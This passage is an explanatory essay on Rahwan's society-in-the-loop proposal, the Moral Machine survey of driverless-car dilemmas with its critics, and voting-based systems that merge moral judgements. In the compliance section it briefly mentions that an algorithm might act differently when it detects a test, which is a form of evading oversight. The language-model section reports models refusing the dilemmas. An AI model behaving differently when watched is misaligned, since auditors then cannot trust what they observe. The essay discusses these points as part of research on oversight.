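# Society-in-the-loop and the algorithmic social contract

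## What society-in-the-loop proposes and where it came from

Society-in-the-loop is Iyad Rahwan's proposal that society as a whole should set and oversee the goals of algorithms that affect very large numbers of people. Rahwan, who studied cooperation between people and machines at the MIT Media Lab, adapted the name from human-in-the-loop, an older engineering term for an arrangement in which a person supervises an automated system, corrects it and is accountable for it. Under his proposal, the people an algorithm affects would negotiate which values it serves and how its benefits and burdens are shared, and would then check that it works as agreed. He called this agreement an algorithmic social contract.

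Critics had already described the problems that *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) addresses. Outsiders could not inspect the software that scored borrowers or directed police patrols. News feeds could limit readers to opinions they already held, and programs that learned from biased records could repeat the bias, so that one bad prediction helped cause the next. Rahwan credits this literature with exposing the problems but finds few comprehensive solutions in it, and his own proposal starts from engineering.

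### The pilot and the autopilot

An autopilot works in a loop. It reads the instruments, compares the aircraft's heading and altitude with the pilot's settings, moves the control surfaces, and reads the instruments again. The pilot takes no part in most of these cycles, but sets the targets, watches the readings and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers have studied this division of labour, called supervisory control, for decades. Rahwan uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which operators program a computer now and then and receive information from it continually, while the computer itself closes the control loop. Machine learning has its own versions. A person who marks an email as spam is correcting a filter, and in one crisis-counselling system a program sorts callers' messages and shows the counsellor the result in real time.

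Rahwan gives the human in the loop two jobs. The first is to spot and correct the system's mistakes. For example, if a credit-scoring system turns down an adult because somebody mistyped his age, a human could catch the error from the applicant's photograph. The second is to be accountable. Nobody has found a way to punish an algorithm, so a person must face the consequences if an automatic system hurts people, which gives that person a reason to prevent the harm. The human need not operate the system directly, and Rahwan counts the programmers who revise a driverless car over several years as humans in a slower loop.

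Both jobs are harder than they sound, even in the cockpit. Ito (2016), then the Media Lab's director, pointed to evidence from medicine and aviation that people wrongly overrule machines, often enough that in some cases it might be better to prevent it. He also saw the opposite danger, that a supervisor grows complacent and lets the machine run. He gives no figures for either problem. If he is right, a person can do one job without the other, because someone who approves whatever the screen shows still takes the blame for decisions she did not really make.

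### When people disagree about the goal

Rahwan describes human-in-the-loop control as a way of serving goals that are shared and uncontested. A pilot, for example, can judge the autopilot on the passengers' behalf because everyone aboard wants to land safely. Rahwan then asks what the equivalent would be for an algorithm that controls millions of driverless cars, news filters that influence the political beliefs of millions of citizens, or algorithms that allocate resources and labour across an entire economy.

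A self-driving car designed to protect passengers a little better may put pedestrians at a little more risk, and the passengers own the car or pay for the ride. A supervisor who watched every trip could catch a faulty sensor, but could not tell by watching whether the car gives pedestrians too little protection, because nobody has agreed on what counts as too little. If the supervisor is an expert, the expert's opinion, or the employer's, becomes the standard. Rahwan objects that human-in-the-loop thinking treats the problem of regulation as solved once that expert is in place.

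He draws the line by both how broad a system's impact is and whether its goals are shared or disputed, but these two criteria can conflict. Autopilots carry enormous numbers of people and hardly anyone disputes their purpose, while a small lender's credit score affects few people and may divide them bitterly. His own examples also fall on both sides of the line. He treats an armed drone as a human-in-the-loop case, where an operator stops it from mistaking a civilian for a combatant, but he lists autonomous weapons among the matters for society, which has to decide how much collateral damage is acceptable, if any. The distinction seems to apply better to questions than to systems. An operator can settle whether the drone has mistaken its target, but it is not up to her alone to decide how many bystanders a strike may kill.

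### The formula and its two agreements

Rahwan summarizes the proposal as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL stands for society-in-the-loop and HITL for human-in-the-loop. Supervisors still watch the system and intervene, but the social contract adds a prior agreement about what they are to enforce. Rahwan says that society has to reach this agreement on two matters.

- **How to trade values against each other.** Security can cost privacy. Different ideas of fairness also collide: a risk score can mean the same thing in two groups, or its errors can fall equally on both, and usually no score does both.
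- **Who reaps the benefits and who pays the costs.** If driverless cars make roads safer, the gain still has to be divided between passengers and pedestrians.

Agreeing on one of these does not settle the other. A city might agree on how much privacy to give up for a given fall in crime and still disagree about whose privacy to give up, since the cameras have to go in somebody's neighbourhood.

Rahwan compares this kind of oversight to the slow process of public feedback on laws and regulations, as opposed to feedback on each small decision, so the public would not vote on individual braking manoeuvres. Besides government algorithms, the proposal covers a company's system if it is in effect sovereign over some important part of people's lives. He expects both state regulation and industry standards to apply the public's expectations to such systems.

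### What he borrows from the social contract tradition

A social contract is an agreement, real or imagined, by which people accept a common authority and its rules in return for what the authority secures for them. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people would give up part of their freedom to a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. Rahwan stresses that this lets strangers make bargains with each other, because a third party will punish whoever breaks them. Hobbes left his sovereign with enormous power. In the next century, Jean-Jacques Rousseau tied legitimate power to the general will, the will of the people as a body that makes laws for itself. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a teaching text on justice, says Rousseau required that all the founding members consent to the terms and that the general will be sovereign over the society and its laws. Rahwan thinks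 modern states keep the efficiency of Hobbes's arrangement while making the sovereign carry out the general will and answer for violations of basic rights. He wants the same for algorithms, but he uses the social contract as a metaphor, and his argument doesn't depend on everyone having consented.

The article ends with a call to create and tame a new "Techno-Leviathan". Rahwan credits the word to Brett Scott, whose 2014 essay for E-International Relations, *Visions of a Techno-Leviathan*, concerns blockchains, the shared ledgers that a network of computers maintains without a central owner. Scott meant the word as a warning. He wrote that the rules of such a system might at first express the general will of those who join, but that a person locked into a contract there has no way to break out. He added that powerful institutions have mostly exerted their power by holding people to contracts,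 which technocrats tend to write and which tend to serve elites. Rahwan does not address this argument, though it bears on his proposal. An algorithm that follows its contract faithfully does not help the weaker party if that party had no say in the terms. Rahwan's best reply would be that he writes of debugging and maintaining the contract as well as programming it, and that he expects human values and technology to keep changing each other, as smartphones have already changed what people regard as private. His plan therefore includes revision, but he does not say who could demand it.

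### Three gaps, and the tools for each

Rahwan asks why nobody has built this yet and finds three gaps between the idea and current practice.

The first concerns articulating values. Legislators, lawyers and ethicists are good at seeing where a system endangers a right, Rahwan writes, but they cannot always state what they expect in a form that engineers can build from. He suggests value-sensitive design, a family of methods for working values into a technology during its design. He also suggests crowdsourcing, including his own Moral Machine, an online survey that had by then gathered over 30 million decisions about driverless cars in unavoidable accidents. A third suggestion is automated sentiment analysis, which would gauge from social media how people react when AI systems do something they find wrong. He accepts the journalist Walter Lippmann's point that lay people cannot master every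 policy question, but gives the public the role of shaping values.

One of the crowdsourcing schemes he cites comes from *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Brill and Freeman, 2015), which proposed putting a number on questions such as how many bags of landfill trash are as bad for society as burning one gallon of gasoline. People would each give an estimate and the system would take the median, which limits the influence of any one extreme answer. Governments could use these numbers to set taxes, and individuals could use them to stop working against one another. The system had not been built, and Conitzer, Brill and Freeman already knew that the medians can contradict one another once a third activity is added to the comparison.

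Surveys, medians and sentiment analysis all rely on measuring values. Whether measurement could capture a general will depends on which of Rousseau's versions one means. In a lecture on the subject, John T. Scott reports a reading in which the term's meaning changed between Rousseau's works. On this reading, it first meant an implicit will of the collective body, detached from deliberation, and later a will that the sovereign people declares by deliberating. Software might conceivably detect an implicit will in what people post, but a declared will requires people to deliberate together, and Rahwan's first set of tools does little to help them do that.

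The second gap is the difficulty of measuring the harms algorithms cause and negotiating the tradeoffs. Algorithms create negative externalities, which are harms to people who had no part in the decision, and long causal chains or opaque code can hide them. Rahwan compares the problem to setting speed limits. A limit of zero would end road accidents but also driving, so regulators look for a balance by trial and correction. With driverless cars, the balance may depend on many subtle design choices, and it can shift after release as the software learns. Rahwan proposes negotiating the tradeoffs through computational social choice, which studies algorithms for aggregating preferences and dividing resources fairly. An alternative he suggests is social contract reasoning, such as Derek Leben's proposal that cars act as rational people would choose if they did not know whether they were passengers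 or pedestrians.

Neither of these is negotiation in the usual sense, because passengers and pedestrians don't bargain with each other. A voting rule turns ballots into a result, and Leben's procedure works out what imaginary people would accept. The article offers no specific tool for the measuring half of the gap. Its closest example is an auditor who runs a car through simulated traffic to see whether it shifts risk from passengers to pedestrians and cyclists.

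That auditor addresses the third gap, verifying compliance. Engineers cannot always describe what their systems do in terms that lawyers and ethicists can compare with a standard. Rahwan thinks reading source code will not help much, because discrimination often arises from how an algorithm interacts with its data. His tools all examine behaviour. They include investigative journalism on algorithms' outputs, professional algorithm auditors, and "oversight programs", which Amitai and Oren Etzioni had proposed as algorithms that monitor other algorithms. He also includes continuous monitoring in real use, since a system might behave differently when it detects a test.

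### From a phrase to an article

In June 2016, before Rahwan had published his own account of the term, Ito published an essay on his website crediting Rahwan as the first person he had heard use it. Rahwan had been telling him about a new study in the journal *Science* that polled people on what a driverless car should do in a dilemma. The essay's main example, however, comes from the courts. At a meeting with philosophers, clergy and technologists, Ito and some others had suggested that machines might replace judges in bail and parole decisions, which he thought machines could well make more accurately. A philosopher and several of the clergy objected that having a human judge mattered more to society than getting the correct answer.

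Ito saw two ways to meet the objection. A human judge could stay in the loop and use the machine as an aid, with the risks he had noted of wrongly overruling it or becoming complacent. Or the public could train the machine itself, so that people felt it fairly represented their various values, and could test and audit it afterwards. He also hoped that if the public had enough input into and control over a driverless car's behaviour, it might accept responsibility for the damage the car did, which would help manufacturers with their product liability problem. This claim is much bolder than the rest, since it would use public consultation to justify moving the cost of accidents from companies to everyone else. Rahwan's article does not repeat it. Ito closed by saying that the work would probably have to redistribute the power that AI brings, and that training machines to appear ethical would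 not be enough.

Rahwan published his first version on Medium on 12 August 2016, under the same title as the later article. In April 2017 he and Ito spoke together at a Harvard event about new kinds of "user interfaces" between machines and society, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI & Society* (2017) page. Rahwan uses the same metaphor in the article, calling modern societies governance machines, some with better user interfaces than others. The journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published the article online on 17 August 2017 and in print in its first issue of 2018, so citations give either year.

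Rahwan acknowledges digital democracy and the publisher Tim O'Reilly's "algorithmic regulation" as forerunners. In O'Reilly's scheme, regulators understand the outcome they want, measure it in real time, let algorithms adjust to new data, and periodically check that the algorithms still work. Rahwan agrees with the scheme and adds that deciding on the outcome is a hard problem that people have to negotiate. This point is probably his main contribution.

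Others have continued to combine the same two ideas. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) treats the governance of AI as a control problem, with monitoring as the observer and institutions as the supervisory controller. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) calls for a "new digital social contract" in which workers, marginalised communities and domain experts take part in design and oversight. For high-stakes decisions, it leaves the final decision and the moral liability with a human.

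### What the article leaves unspecified

Rahwan writes that society must resolve tradeoffs and must agree on who pays. He does not say who calls the parties together. This is more than a matter of administration, because whoever frames the question can change the answer, as Conitzer and colleagues show with a small example. Suppose that everyone accepts that a unit of gasoline does one unit of harm through global warming and one through energy dependence. Three voters value these harms in bags of trash:

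| Voter | Global warming | Energy dependence | Gasoline in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The median answer is 3 bags if the convener asks about gasoline directly, but 2 if the convener asks about the two harms separately and adds the medians. The voters and their opinions are the same in both cases. A car maker, a ministry and a pedestrians' association might each prefer a different way of putting the question, and the article gives no reason to let any of them choose.

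The proposal also doesn't settle who counts as society. Rahwan refers to society as a whole, stakeholders (those who run, use or are affected by a system), the public and citizens as if they were the same people. They nearly are for a city's traffic lights, but not for a news filter with users in a hundred countries. Rousseau is of limited help there because he rejected the idea of a general will of all humanity and located it in a free people within a state, as the encyclopedia entry *General Will* explains. Conitzer and colleagues also put off the question of who takes part, and in what role, until somebody builds a real system.

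Negotiations can also end in deadlock. Democracies handle disagreement by holding a vote. The losers mostly accept the result, and citizens can later replace the people in charge. Rahwan mentions this power to replace leaders when he describes human government, but he names no equivalent for an algorithm that a private company owns. A voting rule would always produce some outcome, but people would first have to accept the rule. Otherwise, if negotiation fails, the system will probably keep running on the settings its developer chose.

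## Asking people what machines should do

Closing Rahwan's gap in articulating values starts with elicitation, which means finding out people's values by asking them or watching their choices. He and his colleagues tried this with the Moral Machine website. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports on 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million people made there between June 2016 and December 2017. The visitors came from 233 countries and territories, and the site ran in ten languages.

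### One dilemma and its variations

In one of the dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes suddenly fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. The visitor sees pictures of the two outcomes and clicks on one to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" Braking earlier is not an option, because the designers wanted to force a difficult choice.

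One answer reveals little about the person's values. Someone who lets the car stay on course may want to save the boy, think jaywalkers should bear the risk they took, put passengers first, or dislike making the car swerve. The website separates these motives by varying the features of the dilemmas independently. Visitors get 13 dilemmas in a session, two for each of six attributes: age, gender, physical fitness, social status, number of characters, and species (people or pets). The thirteenth is entirely random. In the other twelve, the software also picks at random which group survives if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20 that includes a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly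 anyone sees the same one twice.

Awad and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute matters using a statistic called the average marginal component effect. For age it is:

effect of age = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if elderly)

Each probability is an average over all combinations of the other attributes. The software assigns those attributes at random, so they affect the young and the elderly alike and cancel out of the difference. The estimated difference for age was 0.49. Exactly one group survives in a dilemma about age, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and visitors therefore spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The method assumes that a person's answer does not depend on the order of the dilemmas or on which outcome appears on the left, and the team's checks supported both assumptions. The method does not show how people trade one attribute against another,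 such as whether they would save one child instead of three pensioners.

### What people chose, and where

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also moderately favoured pedestrians who crossed legally, and had weaker preferences for women, fit people and people of higher status. They only weakly preferred pedestrians to passengers. When the team compared single characters with an ordinary adult, visitors were most protective of a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They were less protective of a criminal than of a dog, a ranking that Noah Goodall, a transport researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, called unethical.

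Awad and colleagues compared these results with the rules that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving issued in 2017. The commission put human life above animal life, as the public did. It left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and it prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age. That prohibition conflicts with the public's preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the data. The team expected a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child, but did not conclude that regulators should follow the public.

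They also grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by how similar their preferences were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where the preference for humans over pets was also weaker. Respondents from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more, and those from countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare jaywalkers. These correlations were moderate, mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, and the team did not try to establish what caused them.

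Two years later, *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) warned, based on these differences, that a rule protecting law-abiding pedestrians at the expense of jaywalkers might be welcomed in the Netherlands and Singapore but cause anger in the United States, Sweden and Britain. The paper's own data only weakly support this. All five countries preferred to spare law-abiding pedestrians, differing only in how strongly, and a weaker preference for a rule is not a reason to expect anger at it.

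### Who answered

The respondents found the website themselves, often after seeing it in the news, and were not selected to represent a population. About 586,000 of them, a quarter of the total, gave usable details about themselves, and only 27% of these were women. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

The team compared its American respondents with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and found them younger and more often male than the population. It then reweighted them to match the population on gender, age, income and education. The direction and ranking of the effects stayed the same, except for the choice between passengers and pedestrians. This is reassuring about those four characteristics, but reweighting cannot correct for whatever makes someone visit a website about driverless cars. Awad and colleagues accepted that policymakers should not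 treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer. They thought their sample resembled the technically minded people likely to adopt the cars early, but that group leaves out many of the pedestrians those cars will meet.

### Too simple, too improbable, too far from real conduct

The Moral Machine is a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Engineers who build driverless cars are tired of the comparison, and the 2020 article answers seven common objections to it, three of which concern whether the method measures anything useful.

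One objection is that the scenarios are too simple. A real car has more than two options and cannot be certain of their outcomes, while the Moral Machine's characters are always correctly identified and their deaths are certain. Awad and colleagues replied that researchers would learn only about one particular crash from a realistic scenario. Simplifying the scenario lets them change one thing at a time, as in any controlled experiment. This is a fair defence of the method as psychology, but not as a way to decide how cars should drive, and the article says in a footnote that the responses alone are not sufficient to inform the programming of cars.

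Critics also call the scenarios too improbable. The car must be driving too fast near a crossing, its brakes must fail with no other way to stop, and the pedestrians must stay where they are. The team first answered that rare events can matter a great deal, since a single crash of this kind could badly damage public trust. Their better answer was that ordinary journeys involve a version of the same choice.

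Suppose a car is driving between a truck and a cyclist. Every extra few inches it gives the cyclist bring it closer to the truck, which moves a tiny amount of risk from the cyclist to the passenger. No single trip involves a decision about who dies. But over millions or billions of such situations, as Awad told Inside Science, either more cyclists or more passengers will die. He and his colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem, and they illustrate it with two imaginary programs:

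| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Both programs save 80 lives, and neither leaves passengers or cyclists worse off than conventional cars do. Program A prevents 65 of the 80 passenger deaths and 15 of the 20 cyclist deaths. Program B prevents 79 of the passenger deaths but only one of the cyclist deaths. The article leaves open which program is morally preferable.

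The Moral Machine's results do not help much with the statistical problem. The preference for saving more lives does not distinguish between two programs that save the same number. The closest measure is the preference between passengers and pedestrians, which was weak and was the only estimate that did not fully hold up when the team reweighted its American sample. Awad and colleagues say their data do not solve the problem and are only a starting point for studying it.

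The last of the three objections is that what people say in a survey is too far from what they would do on the road. Some researchers would prefer to put people in driving simulators. Awad and colleagues replied that a car follows decisions people made in advance, so they want to know what people think best when they can consider the question calmly, not what a panicking driver does in a split second.

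That reply works for emergency driving but not for buying a car, which people also do calmly and in advance. Scientific American describes earlier studies in which Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Rahwan asked nearly 2,000 people about driverless cars. Participants thought a car should value occupants and pedestrians equally, but they would rather buy one that put its occupants first. Both answers are carefully considered, and a survey that collects only the first will overstate how willing people are to accept the result.

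### When people may choose equal treatment

Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, argue that people appear to support saving the most lives because the Moral Machine presents a narrow choice of cases. Most people think it wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five others, and most would let a parent spare his own four children rather than five strangers. The site includes neither kind of case. Awad and colleagues had acknowledged leaving out family ties, and said that their earlier work found no strong effect from them.

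Furey and Hill also say, mistakenly, that the project does not control for the order of the dilemmas; it counterbalances the order across sessions. Their complaint about ambiguous pictures is better founded. When one of them asked relatives to try the site, some took a figure with a medical symbol for a doctor and others for a patient. The team's checks suggest that such confusion did not inflate the main results, since visitors who opened the written descriptions showed stronger versions of the same preferences.

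A more damaging criticism is that visitors to the website have no way to say that a car should ignore an attribute such as gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can. They recruited roughly representative samples from the United States and Britain, 2,352 people in all, and asked about one attribute at a time. Half had to choose which group the car should save, while the other half could also choose to treat the two groups equally.

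The people who had to choose answered much as the Moral Machine's visitors had, with 87.7% saving women over men. Among those who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives or fewer. Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might well show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars.

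Awad's team argued in an accompanying reply that the new option had an unfair advantage because its wording did not mention killing, and that one could just as accurately describe it as programming the car to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated a similar objection and run a second study of 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad's team pointed out that support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. Support was still 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for status, but on lawfulness a small majority now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

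The reply also included data from a part of the website where visitors could set a slider for each attribute, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, most settings still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and the lawful. For gender, fitness, and the choice between passengers and pedestrians, the most common setting was equality. Status was the exception because people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider. The team thought these users would probably be unhappy if anyone acted on the bias in their earlier choices.

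The two sides agree about status and largely about gender, but they still disagree about age, which matters most for policy because the German commission prohibits it as a criterion. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment of children and the elderly, while the slider users clearly favoured the young. Neither result is conclusive. Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on the dilemmas, so anyone who adjusted it only slightly stayed close to the forced choices. Bigman and Gray's figure comes from the study with the gentler wording. Awad's team acknowledged that people may not have a settled preference on such questions for either method to find.

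### The same question on another day

People with unsettled preferences might answer the same question differently a few days later. Most surveys can't detect this because they ask only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants in ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs came back every time, with the patients and their details in a different order to make the repetition less noticeable. The first study had 30 participants and the second had 82.

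Some of the repeated pairs were easy. Nearly everyone always gave the kidney to a patient who would gain 20 years of life over one who would gain ten and had no offsetting advantage. Other pairs divided people almost evenly. In one, patient A would gain ten years, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. Participants made their own usual choice in this case about 86% of the time.

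Across the controversial cases in both studies, people departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin each time would score only about 40%, because the measure counts departures from whichever answer a person gave more often. Rates varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 14 to 15 points. Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Boerstler and colleagues dropped sessions in which a participant failed an attention check, and participants in the second study almost never used the button that let them take back a choice. People changed their answers more often on questions they found difficult or took longer to answer. For dilemmas closer to the Moral Machine's, Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20% of participants switched sides on whether to sacrifice some people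 to save others.

This instability may do little harm to an average over millions of people, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, though Boerstler and colleagues did not test whether they do. It is a bigger problem for a system that tries to learn one person's views, since the same study found that models fitted to a person's answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions. The instability also complicates methods that save time by choosing each new question based on earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the usefulness of these methods depends on what the designer assumes about people's preferences and how much they vary.

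People's own answers were also unstable in the same cases where they disagreed with each other. Their answers were almost perfectly consistent in the cases where nearly everyone agreed, but a designer hardly needs a survey to settle those.

### From a single crash to a rule for every car

In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argues that more careful questions about individual crashes would not fix the Moral Machine. It presents a single crash and treats the answer as a rule for all cars, but in her words "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". She thinks the question should be what kind of world the rule would create if every car followed it.

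Her main example is the preference for the young. Someone who sees a baby in a stroller and an elderly pedestrian may well choose to save the baby. But if every car in a supermarket car park followed that rule, children could run about safely, while the elderly would risk death whenever a car veered to avoid a child, and so would lose access to public places. Similarly, if cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, everyone would be safer walking in the road than on the pavement. A rule that gives jaywalkers less protection amounts to the death penalty for jaywalking.

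The car park example is exaggerated. If cars faced such choices once in many millions of miles, the elderly could go shopping as safely as before. The argument is much stronger when applied to the statistical trolley problem, because a rule for sharing out small risks affects every trip, and one that gave the old slightly less room would put the same people at a disadvantage each time. Bigman and Gray's results also fit her view to some extent. They asked how cars should be programmed in general, and most people rejected distinctions that people make when choosing between two pictures. The questions were also worded differently, so it is hard to say how much of this is due to asking about general rules instead of single cases.

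Jaques also objects that the format hides options. People who think about the rule rather than the crash will notice that a city can install guardrails, place its crossings better and improve visibility around them, so that fewer cars face the choice. For the remaining cases, she suggests that leaving the outcome to chance may be fairer than legislating winners and losers. Visitors to the Moral Machine can choose none of these options. Awad and colleagues agree that safe driving and appropriate speeds are critically important to the wider debate, but their survey leaves them out, so it cannot measure how much the public would prefer them to the rules it tests.

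### Dilemmas as a test of ethics

Some researchers have used the Moral Machine's data as a benchmark, a dataset and a score for comparing systems. A system does well if its choices match what most people chose. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, calls this a category mistake. Philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear answer. They change one detail at a time to see which ones change people's intuitions, then look for a principle that would explain why. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in an article about abortion, partly because readers have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys. A benchmark treats the intuitions as the right answers, so its scores measure agreement with average opinion rather than whether a system acts ethically.

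LaCroix considers the reply that there may be no moral facts beyond what people accept, in which case average opinion is the best available standard. He grants that the data would then be the right tool, but he thinks researchers often present a fact about society as if it were a fact about ethics. He worries that a company could call its car ethical because it scored well on trolley problems. His criticism is weaker against society-in-the-loop, because Rahwan wanted to know what the public expects and never claimed that surveys reveal moral truth. It is stronger against a voting system for ethical decisions that three of the Moral Machine's researchers helped build from its data.

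Recent studies have put the same dilemmas to language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave 75 model configurations up to 10,000 scenarios each. He estimated the same nine effects that Awad and colleagues had estimated for people, and measured how far each configuration's results lay from the human averages. A model with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, was on average about 21% closer to the human results. Size accounted for only half of the variation. Models that work through a problem at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller models.

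Takemoto says that correctness here means agreement with human preferences, but he also describes the results as evidence of better moral judgement. LaCroix's objection applies to that description. The human averages come from the Moral Machine's self-selected visitors and merge the three clusters of countries into one. They also include the preference for high-status people, which the visitors rejected on the sliders, so a model can improve its score by becoming more biased towards high status. The Moral Machine results have been public since 2018, so a large model may have learned them from its training text.

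*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to answer the dilemmas at first because of built-in safety mechanisms. Unlike a person's refusal to answer a survey, a model's refusal mostly reflects a decision by its developer. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) examines another complication, that a model can answer as whatever persona a researcher assigns to it. These studies are useful for anyone who plans to let a language model make such choices, but they cannot replace asking people, because we can only know whether a model's answers match the public's if we have already asked the public.

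## Combining many judgements into one rule

A car can follow only one set of instructions, so a designer who wants it to reflect people's answers to the Moral Machine has to merge millions of conflicting judgements. Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan tried this with computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that picks the outcome of a crash, intended only for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and the law does not settle the matter.

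### From clicks to a formula

The program starts from 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 visitors made on the website, about 14 each. It represents each outcome with 23 numbers, which record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many of each of the 20 characters there are, and how many victims there are in total.

It then fits a model to each visitor. The model assumes that a person gives every outcome a score by multiplying each feature by a personal weight and adding up the results. It also assumes some random variation in the scores, since people do not always answer alike. The probability that person i prefers outcome X to outcome Z is:

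P(i prefers X to Z) = Φ(βᵢ · (X − Z))

X and Z are the two lists of features, and βᵢ is the person's list of weights. The dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the products. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the sum into the probability that the person chooses X. That probability is 50% if the two scores are equal, 84% if X scores one point higher, and 98% if it scores two points higher. The program searches for the weights that make the person's actual answers most likely.

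A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues average all the weights in advance. When the car meets a new dilemma, it scores each outcome with the average weights and takes the highest score. Suppose there are only two voters and two features:

| | Each pedestrian killed | Each passenger killed |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Voter 2 | −2 | −1 |
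| Average | −1.5 | −2 |

Suppose the car must kill either two pedestrians or one passenger. Voter 1 would rather lose the pedestrians, and scores that outcome −2 and the passenger's death −3. Voter 2 would rather lose the passenger, and scores that outcome −1 and the pedestrians' deaths −4. The averages are −3 for the pedestrians and −2 for the passenger, so the car sacrifices the passenger. The result matches voter 2's preference because her scores are further apart than voter 1's.

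Noothigattu and colleagues use a theorem to justify averaging, though it looks more like arithmetic than voting. If the averaged model represents the public, the outcome it scores highest is a winner under every common voting rule. This holds for any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never harms an option because someone ranked it higher. The designers therefore do not need to choose a voting rule, but this depends on their earlier choice to average.

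### What the accuracy figure measures

The team tested the system on 3,000 dilemmas and reported 98.2% accuracy with two options and 95.1% with ten. Accuracy here means how often the averaged model agreed with a sampled estimate of the vote among the individual models. The results show that averaging loses little, but they don't measure how well the models match the people.

Noothigattu and colleagues could not test that on the real data, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would choose in a new case. They tested it instead on 20 simulated voters whose preferences they knew. With ten features, the fitted models picked the right winner among five options 84.3% of the time when each voter made 30 comparisons, and 92.4% of the time with 100. With 20 features and 30 comparisons, they were right only 74.6% of the time. The Moral Machine has more features (23) and fewer comparisons per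 visitor (about 14).

The team accepts that 14 judgements per person may be too few, but expects much of the error to cancel out over so many people. That is plausible for random error, but not for a bias that most visitors share, such as the preference for high-status characters. The program learns separate weights for an executive and a homeless person. The team concedes that people may object to a car that considers gender or profession at all.

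### Models that vote in people's place

A system with fewer voters and more time can keep all the individual models and hold an election among them for every decision, an approach called virtual democracy. Kahng, Lee and colleagues developed it in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019) for a charity that decides which organisation should receive each food donation. Their models predicted the voters' pairwise choices correctly about 90% of the time. This may be close to the best any model could do, since Boerstler's kidney study showed that people do not always repeat their own answers.

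Kahng and colleagues looked for a voting rule that would give the same result with predicted rankings as with the voters' true rankings. They assumed that each prediction scatters around a voter's true ranking, and that each additional pair of options in the wrong order makes a prediction less likely by a constant factor. They proved that the Borda count is robust to such errors. Under Borda, a voter's last choice among five options gets no points, the next gets one, and so on up to four for the favourite. If two options have clearly different average scores, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

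Rules that follow the majority on each pair of options do not have this protection. Kahng and colleagues constructed a case in which any such rule would probably put some pair in the wrong order, even though the margins between the options were substantial.

Even a perfect prediction of a person's vote replaces only the act of voting. A virtual voter is based on the opinions that person held when the data were collected, and its votes do not change in response to later arguments.

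### Three groups and no winner

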